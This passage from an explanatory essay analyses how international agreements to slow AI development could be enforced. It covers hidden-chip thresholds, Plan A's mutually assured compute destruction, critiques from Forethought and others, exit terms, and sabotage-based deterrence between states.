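| 100,000 | 0.5 percent of about 20 million chips in 2026 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 1 million | 0.5 percent of Plan A's world total in 2029 | 42 minutes | 1 month |

Someone with 16 chips at home would need five years to break the draft treaty's limit and would gain little by it. A government with 100,000 hidden chips could break it within hours, so inspectors would have to find the chips before the training run began. A higher limit would give them more time to respond but would also allow more dangerous models.

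The breakdown point is the number of chips that enforcement cannot reliably find. In *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten put it at roughly 10,000 H100s, and perhaps more if the owner hides them. They conclude that a pause looks enforceable as long as a dangerous system needs more chips than that.

This conclusion depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are. In a year, 10,000 H100s complete about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, six times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Plan A estimates that a determined state could hide ten to a hundred times Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown point, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the breakdown point assumes no concealment. If states can hide that much, training limits alone would give other governments very little warning.

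Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from finding and publishing an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The reader proposed restricting AI knowledge as governments restrict nuclear secrets. The group replied that the plan does slow such research, and that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not remove the danger if both governments had the algorithm, since each could run it secretly.

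### Stored compute and a faster race

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow enormously during the slowdown. It favors improving AI by adding chips over finding better algorithms, because governments can guard buildings full of chips more easily than they can keep algorithms secret. More chips would also let companies use less efficient methods that are easier to check.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects that these chips would make any later race much faster. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, and the AI Futures Project estimates that it would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute. By that estimate, an explosion would be 25 times as fast if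 the deal collapsed in 2033 as it would have been at the start, and about 600 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, which gives a smaller effect of ten times in 2033 and a hundred times in 2040. A year would still shrink to about five weeks and then to under four days. Even air strikes by forces already in place would take three to eleven weeks, including detection. On either assumption, if an agreement failed in 2040, its parties would have no time to organise a response after detecting the violation.

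Plan A addresses this by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own data centres as it left, so that the other could not seize them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

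Forethought doubts that enforcement would work in time. The other side would have to detect cheating in less than a few days, or the cheating country might finish first or copy its model out before losing the data centres. The cheating country might also disable the shutdown devices or send troops to defend the buildings. Forethought worries most that the other side would choose not to act, because the fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would also stop a government from punishing a violation.

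China would have a particular reason to hesitate before destroying the data centres in response to an American violation, because doing so would leave it further behind the United States. Both countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", out of each other's reach, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal. By Forethought's account, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040 if nobody destroyed anything, but only a tenth as much if both relied on cold storage. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild.

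Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to investigate a false alarm. Its other suggestion, to freeze the number of chips first and let software improve slowly, looks safer. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would struggle to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. The drawback is that software improvements leak more easily to covert projects. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. It concedes that stored compute matters little to people who think an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster anyway.

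### Who decides that a violation has happened?

The threat to destroy data centres also requires the parties to agree on what counts as a violation. An essay on the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling this. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents then bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban.

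The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch. An intelligence explosion might be visible only to a panel of experts who disagree. A government would therefore have to worry that its rival would destroy the data centres for some other reason, such as a trade dispute or an unstable leader's impulse, and might refuse to sign. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought openness and mutual vulnerability were an improvement even if governments had to settle each case as it came.

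The Iran deal's Joint Commission and snapback show that rivals can agree on procedures for answering a violation. But snapback takes 65 days, which is too long for a window of two weeks, though it fits one of several months. An AI agreement that let compute grow would need procedures that became faster each year, or rules clear enough that nobody had to deliberate.

### Leaving an agreement

A party can also leave openly, as the United States left the Iran deal and North Korea left the NPT. This is less dangerous than cheating in one respect, because the others know at once. In Gan's example, a follower that announced its exit two years into the pause would still need 5.7 months to catch up, and the leader could restart the same day.

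A notice period would give the other parties more time to respond only if the departing country stayed under inspection until the period ended. The NPT requires three months' notice, but North Korea expelled inspectors before it announced that it was leaving. For an AI agreement, three months would be a large part of Gan's shrinking window and far longer than the whole race that Forethought fears in 2033.

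The technology a country keeps when it leaves an agreement matters more than how much notice it gives. Plan A's cold storage would settle in advance how much compute each side would have if the deal collapsed. Plan A also suggests that the two countries could store models that are inefficient but easy to check, and chips that can run only those models, so that both would have safer technology even if the deal failed. But judging by Forethought's figures, the stores would favour the United States so heavily that China might not accept them. China would also keep the training methods it had learned from American companies during the deal, which no exit term could take back.

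An end date that both sides accept in advance can make cheating less attractive. In Gan's 36-month example, a follower that secretly advanced after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. But a known end date weakened support for the Iran deal because it let one side expand while the other got nothing in return. Under an AI pause, both sides could resume racing on the same day, though with far more chips than when they stopped.

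### Sabotage without an agreement

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state trying to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this form of deterrence, which needs no treaty, mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear to one another, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

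States that can carry out such threats do not have to wait for inspectors or a vote, but they still have to detect the project in time. Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A dangerous training run can look much like an ordinary one, so rivals may not know when to act. An attack may also delay the project by only months, because the attacked state keeps its researchers and probably copies of its models. Defenders can reply that sabotage does not have to be certain to deter a government, and that great powers would consider it anyway if they thought a rival was about to gain permanent control.

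The June 2025 strikes on Iran are the closest test of using sabotage to stop a weapons programme. By the American estimate, they delayed Iran's programme by only about six months, and as a result other governments lost the inspections that would have given them warning. Two AI powers that relied on sabotage would likewise have reason to hide their data centres from each other, which would make a later agreement on inspections harder to reach.
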